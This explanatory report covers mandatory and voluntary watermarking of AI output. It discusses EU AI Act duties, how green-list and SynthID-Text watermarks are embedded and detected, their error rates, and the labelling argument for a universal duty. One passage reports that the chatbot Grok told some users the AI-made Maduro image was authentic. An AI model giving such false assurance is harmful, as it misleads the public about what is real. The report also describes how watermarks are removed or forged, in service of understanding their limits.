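# Mandatory and voluntary provenance watermarking for generative AI

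## What provenance watermarking is and how it came to be required

Provenance watermarking embeds a hidden pattern in the output of a generative AI system so that software can later recognise that the system produced it. "Provenance" means information about where content came from and how it was made or changed. The pattern may be in the pixels of an image, the samples of a sound recording or the choice of words in a text, and people do not notice it. Companies in Europe decided for themselves whether to mark their output until August 2026, when Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, began to require firms that offer generative AI to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form.

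### One image and the people who handled it

On 3 January 2026, US forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Within 20 minutes of Donald Trump's announcement, an X user in Spain using the name Ian Weber posted an AI-generated picture of Maduro in the grip of American soldiers. In *'Never expected this': Creator of viral AI Maduro image comes forward* (2026), an AFP interview published by The Star, Weber said he had typed a short prompt into Nano Banana Pro, an image generator within Google's Gemini, and cropped out the visible Gemini mark before posting. His account had fewer than 78 followers at the time. The picture drew millions of views, many of them under captions calling it the first photo of Maduro in custody. PolitiFact found that users had shared one Facebook post of it 14,000 times.

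Cropping removed only the visible mark. Google also embeds an invisible watermark, SynthID, in the images its systems generate. Since November 2025, anyone has been able to upload an image to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made it, as Google announced in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025). Fact-checkers did this with the Maduro picture and got a positive result. But when Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran several versions through Google's reverse image search, it flagged only some as Google AI. Cropping, filters or screenshots may explain the misses. The European Broadcasting Union's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* examined a copy to which someone had added a date stamp and a grainy effect, and the detector found the watermark only in small areas of it.

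Weber learned nothing from the watermark, since he knew what he had made. X could have learned at upload that the picture came from Google's AI, if it had access to Google's detector and used it. A user who saw the picture could have learned the same thing, but only by suspecting it, guessing that it might have been made with Google's tools, and checking it in Gemini. Many people did suspect it, but they asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, which in some cases replied that the image was authentic.

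Even people who used the right tool got limited information. Full Fact reports that, according to Google, a SynthID result does not show whether AI created a whole image or altered an existing one. A negative result would have been even less informative, because the unflagged copies showed the same fake scene as the flagged ones.

### What each tool can show

People, including lawmakers, use the word "watermarking" loosely. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reviews 49 bills, laws and policy documents from the United States and the EU. In some of them, the term covers only invisible patterns. In others, it also covers metadata, or every method of tracing content. These differences matter because the methods fail in different ways.

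A **watermark**, in the narrow sense, is part of the content itself. In *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), NIST, the US government's standards institute, gives the example of a program that alters the least significant bit of certain pixels, which changes their colour too slightly for anyone to see. Reading the mark requires a detector, which usually relies on a secret key held by the provider. Every detector misses some marked content and wrongly reports a mark in some unmarked content. The share of unmarked content that it wrongly flags is its false-positive rate. Srinivasan (2024) points out in *Detecting AI fingerprints* that a company can build a detector only for its own watermark. Detecting a mark is therefore good evidence that the content came from that company's system, but failing to detect one doesn't rule out that another system made the content or that editing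 destroyed the mark.

**Signed metadata** is a record attached to the content's file. A cryptographic signature lets software check who issued the record and whether anyone has tampered with it since. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Google, OpenAI, Sony, Nikon and the Associated Press. The record can hold far more than a typical watermark, including the tool that made an image and any later edits, and a camera maker can use the same method to vouch for a real photograph. But the record is easy to lose. A screenshot, for example, is a new file without the original's metadata. Kohli and Richardson wrote that images from Nano Banana Pro in the Gemini app would carry C2PA records from November 2025, so Weber's original file probably had one, but anyone who saw only a screenshot of it had no record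 to read. NIST suggests using both methods together. The watermark is more likely to survive sharing across platforms, and the metadata provides details to people whose copy still has it.

A provider can also keep a **log** of everything its system generates, without altering the content. To save space, it may store only a fingerprint of each item, a short code that is nearly the same for similar items, and compare new content against the stored fingerprints. This could identify an image that had lost both its watermark and its metadata, but it also gives the company a lasting record of what its users made. In 2024, NIST noted that researchers had not yet studied the idea extensively, including how well it would scale and how it would affect privacy.

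Other **detectors need no mark**. They are machine-learning models that look for statistical traces of AI generation, so they can examine output from any company, whether or not it cooperates. Euronews (2026) reported that Detesia, a German start-up, ran its models on the Maduro picture and found "substantial evidence" of AI generation. Such tools give only a likelihood, so the EBU's fact-checkers put more trust in the SynthID result. Srinivasan doubts that even a 1% false-positive rate is low enough for many uses, including education. At that rate, a university that checked 1,000 honestly written essays would wrongly accuse about ten students. OpenAI released a detector of this type and later withdrew it.

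A **label** is a notice that people can see or hear, such as the small ghost icon that Snapchat puts on its AI images. People can notice a label without using software or already suspecting that AI made the content, but removing it can take a few seconds with a cropping tool, as Weber showed.

None of these methods shows whether a picture represents events accurately. NIST warns that transparency about origins can create false trust, such as when someone takes a legitimate photograph out of context. In the week of Maduro's capture, for example, people shared a video with claims about the US strikes on Venezuela. Full Fact found that it dated from 2024, which a search for AI marks would not have revealed.

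### Who marks and who labels

EU law assigns marking and labelling to different parties. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark output, with a watermark, signed metadata or both, so that software can identify it as AI-generated. The European Commission's FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name. The definition includes firms based outside the EU.

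Article 50(4) makes the **deployer** responsible for labelling. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as an advertising company. Deployers must tell people when they show them a deepfake, meaning AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also label AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The provider's hidden mark does not meet these duties, because people should be able to perceive the disclosure without any special tool. California's S 942 similarly distinguishes a "manifest" disclosure, which people can easily perceive, from a "latent" one.

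The Act does not cover hosting services, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, although the Commission's guidelines "strongly encourage" them to preserve marks and labels. A company can have more than one of these roles, for example if it runs a social network and also offers its own image generator.

Weber's picture shows how much this arrangement depends on the provider, because in a case like his the provider's hidden mark is the only signal that the Act requires. If Article 50 had already applied in January 2026, Google would have had to mark the image. Weber probably would not have had to label it, since the Act excludes personal, non-professional use, and the Commission's own example of such use is a private individual who generates deepfakes and spreads them on social media. If he had regularly earned money from it, he would have counted as a deployer. X, as a host, would have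 had no duty under the Act to look for the mark or to show it to anyone.

### Between voluntary and mandatory

"Voluntary" and "mandatory" are the two ends of a range, and most real policies fall somewhere between them.

Where watermarking is voluntary, each company decides whether to use it. Google chose to build SynthID. OpenAI developed a text watermark but decided not to use it, citing false positives, the stigma it might attach to non-native speakers who use AI legitimately, and how easily it can be removed.

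In July 2023 the White House announced that major AI companies had promised to develop "robust technical mechanisms" for letting users know when audio or visual content was AI-generated. A company that breaks the pledge may damage its reputation, but no law on marking backed it. The European Parliament briefing *Generative AI and watermarking* records that the G7 group of large economies made a similar request of companies. By September 2025 Fábrega and colleagues knew of only three companies that had deployed invisible watermarks: Google, Meta and Amazon.

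Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but the underlying duty to mark AI-generated content is mandatory. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page stresses that it adds nothing to what the Act already requires. A provider that signs can show compliance by following the Code's measures. One that doesn't sign has to prove by other means that its marking is adequate, and may face more requests for information. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the Code is so far the only EU-wide framework for this purpose with the Commission's endorsement. Providers can therefore choose how to comply, but they have a strong incentive to sign.

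Article 50(2) requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", but it does not specify a particular kind of watermark. A more prescriptive rule would dictate the form of the mark or ban content that lacks it. The European Parliament's briefing cites China's steps to ban AI-generated images without watermarks as an example.

American legislators have passed few of their bills on disclosing or tracing AI content. The collection that Fábrega and colleagues studied, which runs from 2022 to the start of 2025, includes 42 such state and federal bills, some of which cover only election advertising. Six became law, and most of the others lapsed when the legislative session ended.

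### The dates

The path from pledge to obligation took a little over three years.

- **July 2023:** The White House announces the companies' voluntary commitments.
- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act, dated 13 June 2024, enters into force. Its transparency duties are to apply two years later, as the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) sets out.
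- **10 June 2026:** The Commission publishes the Code of Practice.
- **20 July 2026:** The Commission publishes its interpretation of Article 50, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).
- **2 August 2026:** Article 50 begins to apply. New generative AI systems must mark their output from the day they enter the EU market.
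- **2 December 2026:** The transition ends for systems that were on the market before 2 August. From this date their providers must mark output too, as Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reminded readers that morning.

Companies were still explaining their plans when the requirement took effect. In August, Anthropic explained how it would mark text generated by its Claude models, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

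### The question of a minimum for all

The EU has decided, at least for now, to require marking in its own market, but whether that was a good decision is still open to debate. Other governments have yet to decide whether the law should require marking from every provider as a baseline safeguard, whatever the risk of the particular use, or let each firm judge whether marking is worth the trouble.

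Weber's picture supports arguments both for and against mandatory watermarking. Google had marked it months before any EU duty applied, which suggests that at least some large companies will do this unprompted. But the fact-checkers had a watermark to find only because Weber happened to use Google's tool. If the generator had left no mark, they would have had to rely on estimates like Detesia's, on odd reflections and textures, and on comparison with genuine photographs of Maduro in custody. A universal duty is meant to close that gap, but it would also bind small firms and developers who release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify without the developer's knowledge. Sceptics can also fairly reply that the picture kept spreading even though it carried a mark and reporters found it quickly.

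## How watermarks are embedded and detected, and how reliable they are

A law that requires every provider to mark its output can work only if detectors find the marks in most marked content and rarely report them in unmarked content, even after people copy, crop or edit the content. The reliability of current methods varies by medium. Text leaves less room to hide a signal than an image does, and most of the measured weaknesses are in text watermarks.

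### Green words and the z-score

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and a typical model has a vocabulary of 50,000 or more. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution, and the software draws the next token from it at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", after which "overcast" and "grey" are both likely and "sugary" is very unlikely.

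A text watermark uses a secret key to influence this draw. The simplest well-known method comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. For each new token, the software does the following:

1. It combines the previous token with the key to produce a seed, a number that starts a random number generator. Anyone with the key can produce the same seed again later.
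2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list, which contains a fixed share γ of all tokens, and a "red" list with the rest.
3. The software adds a fixed bonus to the model's raw score for every green token, then converts the scores into probabilities as usual.
4. It draws the next token from these altered probabilities.

The bonus matters most when several next tokens are similarly likely. The bonus in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' main example turns an even choice between "overcast" and "grey" into about 88 to 12 if only "overcast" is green. But after "Barack", the score for "Obama" is usually so far ahead that a bonus for other tokens rarely changes the outcome. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also analysed a stricter version that never uses red tokens. It leaves a stronger mark, but the model cannot write "Obama" after "Barack" when "Obama" is red.

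Detection requires the text and the key, but not the model. The detector recreates the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are green. In text that someone wrote without the key, a share of about γ will be green by chance. The detector then calculates how far the count is above that level:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, half of the vocabulary is green at each step, and the detector counts 130 green tokens. Chance alone would give about 100. The denominator is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.07, which is the standard deviation of the count in unmarked text. So z is 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest reporting a mark when z is above 4, a score that unmarked text should reach about three times in 100,000. This passage would therefore count as marked, but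 it would fall just short with 128 green tokens.

The same share of green tokens is much stronger evidence of a watermark in a longer text. If 13 of 20 tokens are green, z is only 1.3, which is unremarkable, but if 520 of 800 are green, z is 8.5, even though the share is 65% in both cases. A short social media post may therefore contain too little evidence for a confident result, however well the watermark works.

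To test the method, Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 passages of 200 tokens with OPT-1.3B, an early open-weight model. The passages contained nearly 160 green tokens on average, and the detector identified 98.4% of the passages at the threshold of 4. In most of the passages it missed, the model had little choice of words, typically because it was reciting memorised text.

Researchers still use this score, for example in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026). But the false-positive rate calculated from it is approximate, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the true rate is higher. Repetition is one possible cause of error. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name 30 times will contain 30 green tokens from one coincidence. A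 detector can avoid this by counting each repeated phrase once. To know its real false-positive rate, a provider still has to measure it on a large collection of unmarked text.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

The green-list method changes the model's probabilities, so it can make the text slightly worse. SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini and Anthropic has adapted for Claude, can avoid this. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it chooses each token through a knockout tournament. With three rounds, it works like this:

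1. The software produces a seed from the key and the previous four tokens.
2. It uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary three scores, one for each round. Each score is 0 or 1, as if from a coin toss.
3. It draws eight candidates from the model's unaltered distribution. The same token can appear more than once.
4. The candidates meet in pairs. In the first round, the token with the higher first score goes through, and chance settles ties. The second and third scores decide the next two rounds in the same way, and the winner becomes the next token.

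Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would require more than a billion candidates. Software can avoid drawing them all by calculating how each round changes the probabilities. In one of their tests, the time to generate a token rose by 0.57%.

The detector recomputes the score of each token in a text and averages the scores. In unmarked text, the average should be close to 0.5. It should be higher in marked text, because tokens with higher scores are more likely to be chosen during generation.

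This can leave quality unchanged because the tournament, averaged over many seeds, selects each token exactly as often as the model would have. If the model gives "overcast" a probability of 70% and "grey" 30%, a single round with two candidates will have "overcast" twice 49% of the time and "grey" twice 9% of the time. The remaining 42% of rounds have one of each, and the scores determine the winner. Across different seeds, the scores favour each word equally often, so "overcast" wins half of these rounds, or 21%, which brings its total to the original 70%. The same reasoning applies to every later round, and *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the theorem for any number of them. With three candidates in each match, however, "overcast" would fall to about 68%.

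Any one seed does change the probabilities. If the seed gives "grey" a 1 and "overcast" a 0, "grey" wins every match between the two and its probability rises from 30% to 51%. Readers can't notice this because the next seed may favour "overcast", but the detector recreates the seed and can therefore detect the change.

The calculation also shows why predictable text is hard to mark. The winner of a single round has an average score of 0.625 when two words are equally likely, but only 0.505 when one word has a 99% probability. The average expected by chance is 0.5. In Anthropic's example, a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work has reached "Principia" and only "Mathematica" can follow, so the watermark cannot influence the choice of word.

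The guarantee has limits. When the same four tokens recur in a response, they produce the same seed, which would favour the same words again, so the software leaves the repeat unmarked. Each answer is as good as it would be without the watermark, but answers to the same prompt become somewhat more alike. A provider can also use more than two candidates in each match, which makes the watermark easier to detect but reduces quality somewhat.

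Google tested the two-candidate version on live traffic by sending some Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Human raters who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side also had no significant preference.

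### Image watermarks and signed files

An image has millions of pixel values that can be adjusted to embed a watermark, while text can carry one only where there is a suitable choice of words. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system, which had marked more than ten billion images and video frames when the paper was written. The system adds the watermark after the image is generated, so Google can use the same system for all its generators.

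The system consists of two neural networks trained together. An encoder marks an image with small changes, and a decoder tries to tell marked images from unmarked ones. Between the two steps, the training software randomly applies everyday alterations such as compression, so the networks learn a pattern that the decoder can still recognise afterwards. A limit on how different the marked image may look from the original keeps the pattern invisible. After training, the developers set the decoder's threshold to produce the false-positive rate they want.

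A stronger pattern is easier to detect but also easier to see. Gowal and colleagues tested visibility by showing team members the original and marked versions of an image side by side and asking which was which. They aimed for a success rate between 40% and 60%, close to chance. Black-and-white photographs and logos with a few flat colours were especially hard to mark invisibly because they have little detail to hide a pattern in.

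A C2PA record, a form of signed metadata, contains statements about the file's origin and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. The provider's software signs the record with a private cryptographic key. To check the record, a program recalculates the hash, verifies the signature and checks whether the issuer of the signer's certificate is on a list of trusted issuers. C2PA (2025) points out that a valid result doesn't show that the statements are true.

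The signature gives a definite answer where a watermark gives only a probability, but any change to the file, even an invisible one, makes the hash wrong. Social media platforms routinely resize and recompress uploads, and C2PA acknowledges that this often removes records or stops them from matching.

The main reason to combine watermarks with metadata is that a watermark can hold an identifier that stays in the image when the metadata is gone. If the provider has stored a copy of the signed record in an online repository, software can read the identifier and retrieve the record. If both the watermark and the metadata are missing, software can search by fingerprint. This search may return a similar image's record, so C2PA recommends that a person check the match.

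Text needs two layers because people often copy a chatbot's answer out of the window, which leaves no file to attach a record to. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a watermark in all text from supported Claude models and C2PA records on supported files such as PNG and JPEG images.

### An independent test of text watermarks

Google ran its live-traffic comparison on its own product, and outsiders cannot repeat it because they cannot switch the watermark off. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) instead tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The tests used the setting that preserves the model's probabilities.

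The researchers generated three answers to each of 500 open-ended questions: one with the watermark, one without it from the same random starting point, and one without it from a different starting point. Comparing the two unmarked answers showed how much ordinary answers vary by chance. They did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each, and ran the resulting programs to see whether they worked.

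The watermark had no measurable effect on the quality of prose. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to another language model, fell by 0.3% on both models, less than the 1.5% change on Llama from changing only the starting point. An AI judge compared marked and unmarked answers without labels showing which were marked. It rated most pairs as ties, and the marked answers had overall win rates of 50.1% and 51.5%.

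The results for code were slightly less reassuring. On Gemma, 61.8% of watermarked programs passed their tests, against 61.4% of unmarked ones. On Llama, 60.7% of watermarked programs passed, against 63.8% of unmarked ones, a statistically significant difference. The method preserves probabilities only on average across many seeds, so a single key might give slightly worse results on a particular set of problems, which could explain the gap on Llama. Either way, the results give little support to the fear that watermarking ruins code.

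Detection was much weaker. Nemecek and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of unmarked texts would trigger a false alarm. At 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, the detector found the mark in 39% of watermarked prose samples from each model. At 400 tokens, it found the mark in 59% of samples from Gemma and 56% from Llama.

The detector did little better than chance on code. It scored 0.55 and 0.57, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 for full-length prose, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Code often has to be exact, so the model had few free choices, and most of the programs were short. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could have told them apart.

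These rates are well below the 98.4% that Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported, at a far lower false-positive rate, for 200-token passages. Much of the gap is probably because the green-list test changed the model's probabilities, which produces a stronger mark, and used an older model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer candidates for the next token, and that training on human feedback can strengthen this tendency. As models improve, it may become harder to watermark text detectably without affecting its quality.

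A provider could perhaps get better results than Nemecek and colleagues, who scored each text by a simple average, by using the trained detector that Google's open-source release also includes. Better watermarks may help too. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) found that in routine tasks, Llama and Mistral models gave a single token at least half of the probability in more than 90% of steps, and it introduced two watermarks designed for these conditions. On coding tasks, the better of the two, HeavyWater, gave stronger statistical evidence than SynthID-Text while also preserving the model's average probabilities. The near-chance result on code is therefore partly a weakness of one method, although no method can mark a program that has only one correct form.

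### How far to trust a positive result

The share of flagged texts that really carry a watermark depends on how common watermarked text is among the texts checked, so a false-positive rate of 1% does not mean that 99% of flagged texts are watermarked.

Suppose a publisher checks 10,000 texts with a detector that finds 59% of watermarked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The 59% is the best rate that Nemecek and colleagues measured at 400 tokens. The table shows the results if 20% of the texts are watermarked and if only 2% are.

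| Texts that carry a mark | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,180 | 80 | 94% |
| 200 (2%) | 118 | 98 | 55% |

The detector is equally good in both cases, but the second has many more unmarked texts to produce false alarms and fewer marked ones to find, so a flag is correct only slightly more than half the time. A newsroom that checks a suspicious article can treat a flag as a reason to investigate. But a university that screens every essay in a course where hardly anyone uses AI would accuse almost as many innocent students as guilty ones.

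A stricter threshold reduces false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of unmarked texts and still found 59% of marked ones, about 92% of its flags in the second case would be correct. In practice, though, a stricter threshold also misses more marked text unless the passages are longer. A detector can also return "uncertain", as Google's released text detector does.

The absence of a flag is also weak evidence. In the first case, the detector misses 820 marked texts, so about 9% of the texts it doesn't flag carry a mark. Someone who treated all unflagged texts as free of AI would be wrong about these, and about any AI text from systems that use another watermark or none.

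Correctly detecting a watermark does not show who wrote the text. Anthropic states that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited, so a person who wrote an article and asked Claude to rework it may get a positive result. Researchers have published few error rates for these mixed texts, according to Nemecek and colleagues, although such texts are likely to be common wherever people use AI as an editor.

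### What marks survive

Image watermarks can survive most ordinary handling. Gowal and colleagues designed SynthID to withstand compression, resizing, cropping and common photo filters. In their tests, a version that Google offers to partners outperformed the other methods across a wide range of these changes. Watermarks do not always survive, however, as the edited copies of the Maduro picture showed.

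A text watermark survives copying and pasting because it is in the words themselves, and it can also survive light editing. In a 1,000-token passage watermarked with the strict green-list method, every token starts out green. If an editor who doesn't know the lists changes 200 tokens, about 200 will end up red, and z will still be around 19. Real watermarks start from a weaker signal and so tolerate less editing, but the principle is the same. Anthropic expects that light editing probably won't remove Claude's watermark completely.

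Heavier editing weakens the watermark, though longer passages can partly make up for this. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) tested a green-list watermark in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*. On the scale where 0.5 is guessing, the detector scored above 0.95 when 150 marked tokens sat inside a human-written passage of 600. When GPT-3.5 or a specialised model paraphrased the text, the score fell from almost 1 but stayed above 0.85 at 200 tokens. Volunteers who reworded passages to remove the watermark weakened it more, but the detector could still find it after 800 tokens on average, with a false-positive rate of one in 100,000.

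The systems that providers now use are unlikely to match those results. The green-list watermark in those tests was stronger than the quality-preserving version of SynthID-Text, which was hard to detect even in 400 tokens of unedited prose. Nemecek and colleagues reviewed the wider research and concluded that paraphrasing by a second model substantially weakens text watermarks and that translation destroys them. Anthropic lists heavy editing, paraphrasing and translation among the reasons its detector may find no watermark. If Claude translates a text, the translation carries a watermark because Claude chose every word.

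Signed metadata is the easiest mark to lose by accident. Taking a screenshot of a file, uploading it, converting it to another format or saving it again can remove the record. Editing can also make the signed record disagree with the watermark in the text.

A marking duty will therefore work best when people share AI-generated content largely unchanged and make no serious effort to hide its origin. In theory, a sufficiently capable and determined person can remove any watermark that does not degrade the content. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) warns that people can also forge watermarks to give content a false origin.

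## The argument from product labelling

A shopper cannot see whether a sauce contains peanuts, but its manufacturer knows the recipe. EU law therefore makes the manufacturer name peanuts on the jar, even though most shoppers have no allergy. AI output looks like a similar case. The provider knows that its system made a picture, the people who later see it do not, and a mark could tell them. Written out in steps, the argument is:

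1. People cannot reliably tell AI output from other content.
2. The provider can disclose its origin cheaply.
3. Those who need the information are mostly third parties who have no contract with the provider.
4. Disclosure improves their decisions.
5. Only a uniform duty makes disclosure dependable.

If all five premises hold, marking should be a baseline safeguard for every provider. The evidence for the first three is fairly good. Most of the disagreement is about whether disclosure helps people decide, and whether requiring it of every provider would make it dependable.

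### What other labels do

Product labels differ in who reads them and what they state, and an AI mark does not match any of them exactly.

| Label | Who has the information | Who reads it | What it states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergen list | Food manufacturer | Shoppers with allergies and people who cook for them | The food contains a named ingredient |
| Nutrition table | Food manufacturer | Shoppers | Amounts of energy, fat, salt and so on |
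| EU energy label | Appliance manufacturer, after a standard test | Buyers of appliances | An efficiency class from A to G |
| CE mark | Manufacturer, for riskier products with an outside assessor | Mainly officials and traders | The manufacturer declares that the product meets EU requirements |
| AI mark | Provider | Software run by platforms, fact-checkers or researchers | A particular AI system made or altered the content |

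Allergen lists have the simplest logic, because a person with a sesame allergy who reads "sesame" knows not to eat the product. In 2016, 15-year-old Natasha Ednan-Laperouse died after eating a baguette with sesame baked into the dough, which came from a British sandwich chain. UK law did not require an ingredient list on each item that a shop made and packed on its premises until 2021. It is hard to measure how many reactions such labels prevent, because nobody records when people decide against buying a product after reading its label.

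*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) combined 60 studies and found that nutrition labels cut people's energy intake by about 7% and the artificial trans fat in manufacturers' products by about 64%. Energy labels may have had a similar effect on appliances. According to the European Commission, about two thirds of the fridges and washing machines sold in 2006 were in class A, and by 2017 more than 90% were in the better classes that the EU had since added. The labels don't account for all of this improvement, because EU minimum standards were removing the least efficient models from sale over the same period.

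Labels can therefore work even when few people read them, provided that manufacturers improve their products to avoid a bad label. An AI provider can't respond in the same way, because changing a generated picture doesn't alter the fact that it was generated. So a mark has to work through the people who receive the content, or by discouraging users who would otherwise pass it off as something else.

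### Whether people can tell

Most recent research supports the premise that people are poor at recognising AI output. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026. Researchers in 17 of the studies (2,285 participants) doubted that people could do better than chance, while those in six others (916 participants) concluded that they could. People did best with voices, where all three estimates were clearly above 50%, compared with three of seven for images and two of 24 for text.

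The result for text partly reflects small samples. Ramos based the margins of error on the number of judges, and several studies had fewer than ten, so even quite good judges could not have produced a clear result. There were also exceptions, such as two people who rated applications to a physical therapy course and identified AI-written personal statements 97% and 99% of the time. In a study of 21 women who chatted with an unseen partner, those who knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI judged correctly 85% of the time, against 52% for those who did not know.

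It used to be easier to tell whether a video was real. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 AI-generated ones. The participants were right 60% of the time overall. They identified 79% of the AI clips animated from a still image but only 43% of those made from a text prompt. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, used clips of one person speaking to an audience or a camera, the format of many political deepfakes. People correctly identified 52.6% of the AI videos and 76.0% of the real ones.

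Those figures are better than guessing, but they would be of little use in a social media feed. If 100 of every 1,000 videos were AI-generated, a viewer with this accuracy would suspect 53 of them, along with 216 of the 900 real videos. About four in five of the suspected videos would be real.

With voices, too, how well people detect AI output depends on what they are asked to judge. Listeners may notice that a voice is artificial more often than they notice a fake image, yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, cites a study in which people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases. That finding matters more to a family that receives a call from a supposed relative.

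None of this proves that people always need to know whether a text is AI-generated. Ramos observes that the remedy proposed in much of this research is to stop treating polished writing as evidence of merit, rather than to improve detection. An admissions panel that scored only an applicant's checkable experience would have less reason to ask who or what wrote the application.

### What disclosure costs the provider

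A provider that runs its own model can watermark its output cheaply. In the tests described earlier, SynthID-Text barely slowed generation and had little effect on quality. But the provider also has to manage keys, run a detector and measure the detector's false-positive rate. These costs are not much lower for a small firm, so they take up a larger share of its budget.

The stronger argument is that everyone except the provider would find the same information much harder to obtain. Shykula and colleagues tested automatic detectors that need no watermark, and these did little better than chance on their videos. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that developers train generative models to produce content that resembles human work as closely as possible, so every improvement in a model removes some of the flaws that detectors rely on. With a watermark,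 the provider adds a signal for the detector to find. It makes sense to ask the provider to record what it already knows, particularly when others would have to reconstruct it from flawed evidence.

This reasoning fits hosted services much better than open-weight models. A developer can add watermarking code to an open-weight model at little cost, but can't guarantee that people who download the model will keep the code. The Council on Foreign Relations' 2024 *Beyond Watermarks* reports that removing the watermark from Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, meant disabling a single line of code.

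### Why the market may not supply the information

The watermark in Ian Weber's picture of Maduro could have helped the millions of people who saw the picture on X, who had no dealings with Google over it. Other outsiders also have an interest in watermarks. AI developers, for example, may want to keep AI output out of their training data. Fábrega and colleagues list training models on other models' output among the problems that have drawn attention to marking.

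The premise doesn't hold when someone asks a chatbot for advice, because that person is both the user and the reader and already knows that the answer came from an AI. But when people pass content on, the reader is usually someone other than the user, so the economics differ from those of most product labels.

Information is asymmetric when one side of a deal knows something that the other does not. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) described how this can lower the quality of used cars on sale: buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price, and owners of good cars refuse to sell for that. Compulsory disclosure is one remedy. In 1981, however, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers that good sellers may disclose without any law, and that this can force nearly everyone else to follow, a result known as "unraveling".

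Suppose that five firms sell salad dressings that a fully informed buyer would value at €1, €2, €3, €4 and €5 a bottle.

- If no firm discloses its quality, buyers offer the average, €3. The firms with the €4 and €5 dressings can earn more by proving their quality, so they do.
- Buyers now know that a silent firm sells a dressing worth €1, €2 or €3, and they offer €2. The firm with the €3 dressing discloses.
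- The average of the last two is €1.50, so the firm with the €2 dressing discloses as well.
- Only the worst firm is silent, and its silence tells buyers what it sells.

The process stops early if disclosure is expensive. If labelling cost 60 cents a bottle, the firm with the €2 dressing would spend 60 cents to gain 50, so it would stay silent and buyers could not tell its product from the worst. Alan Mathios's *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000) reports a similar pattern in salad dressing sales at New York supermarkets around the time the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s. The low-fat dressings already carried labels voluntarily. Many of the fattier ones did not, although their fat content varied widely, and the fattiest lost sales once the law made them disclose it.

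Unraveling depends on buyers who reward disclosure and are suspicious when it is missing. With an AI watermark, the viewer who benefits doesn't pay the provider, and the user who does pay may prefer an unmarked picture. A shopper who picks up an unlabelled bottle knows whose product it is, but a viewer who finds no watermark can't hold its absence against any firm, because the picture might be a photograph.

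A food label mainly corrects a problem between buyer and seller. A marking duty would address harm to people outside the transaction, much as a limit on exhaust fumes does. This strengthens the case for a law, because those people cannot protect themselves by shopping elsewhere. It also means the next premise needs stronger evidence, because a duty imposed for their sake is hard to defend if the information does not help them make better decisions. Providers may still have their own reasons to mark their output, which the next section examines.

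### What labels do to belief

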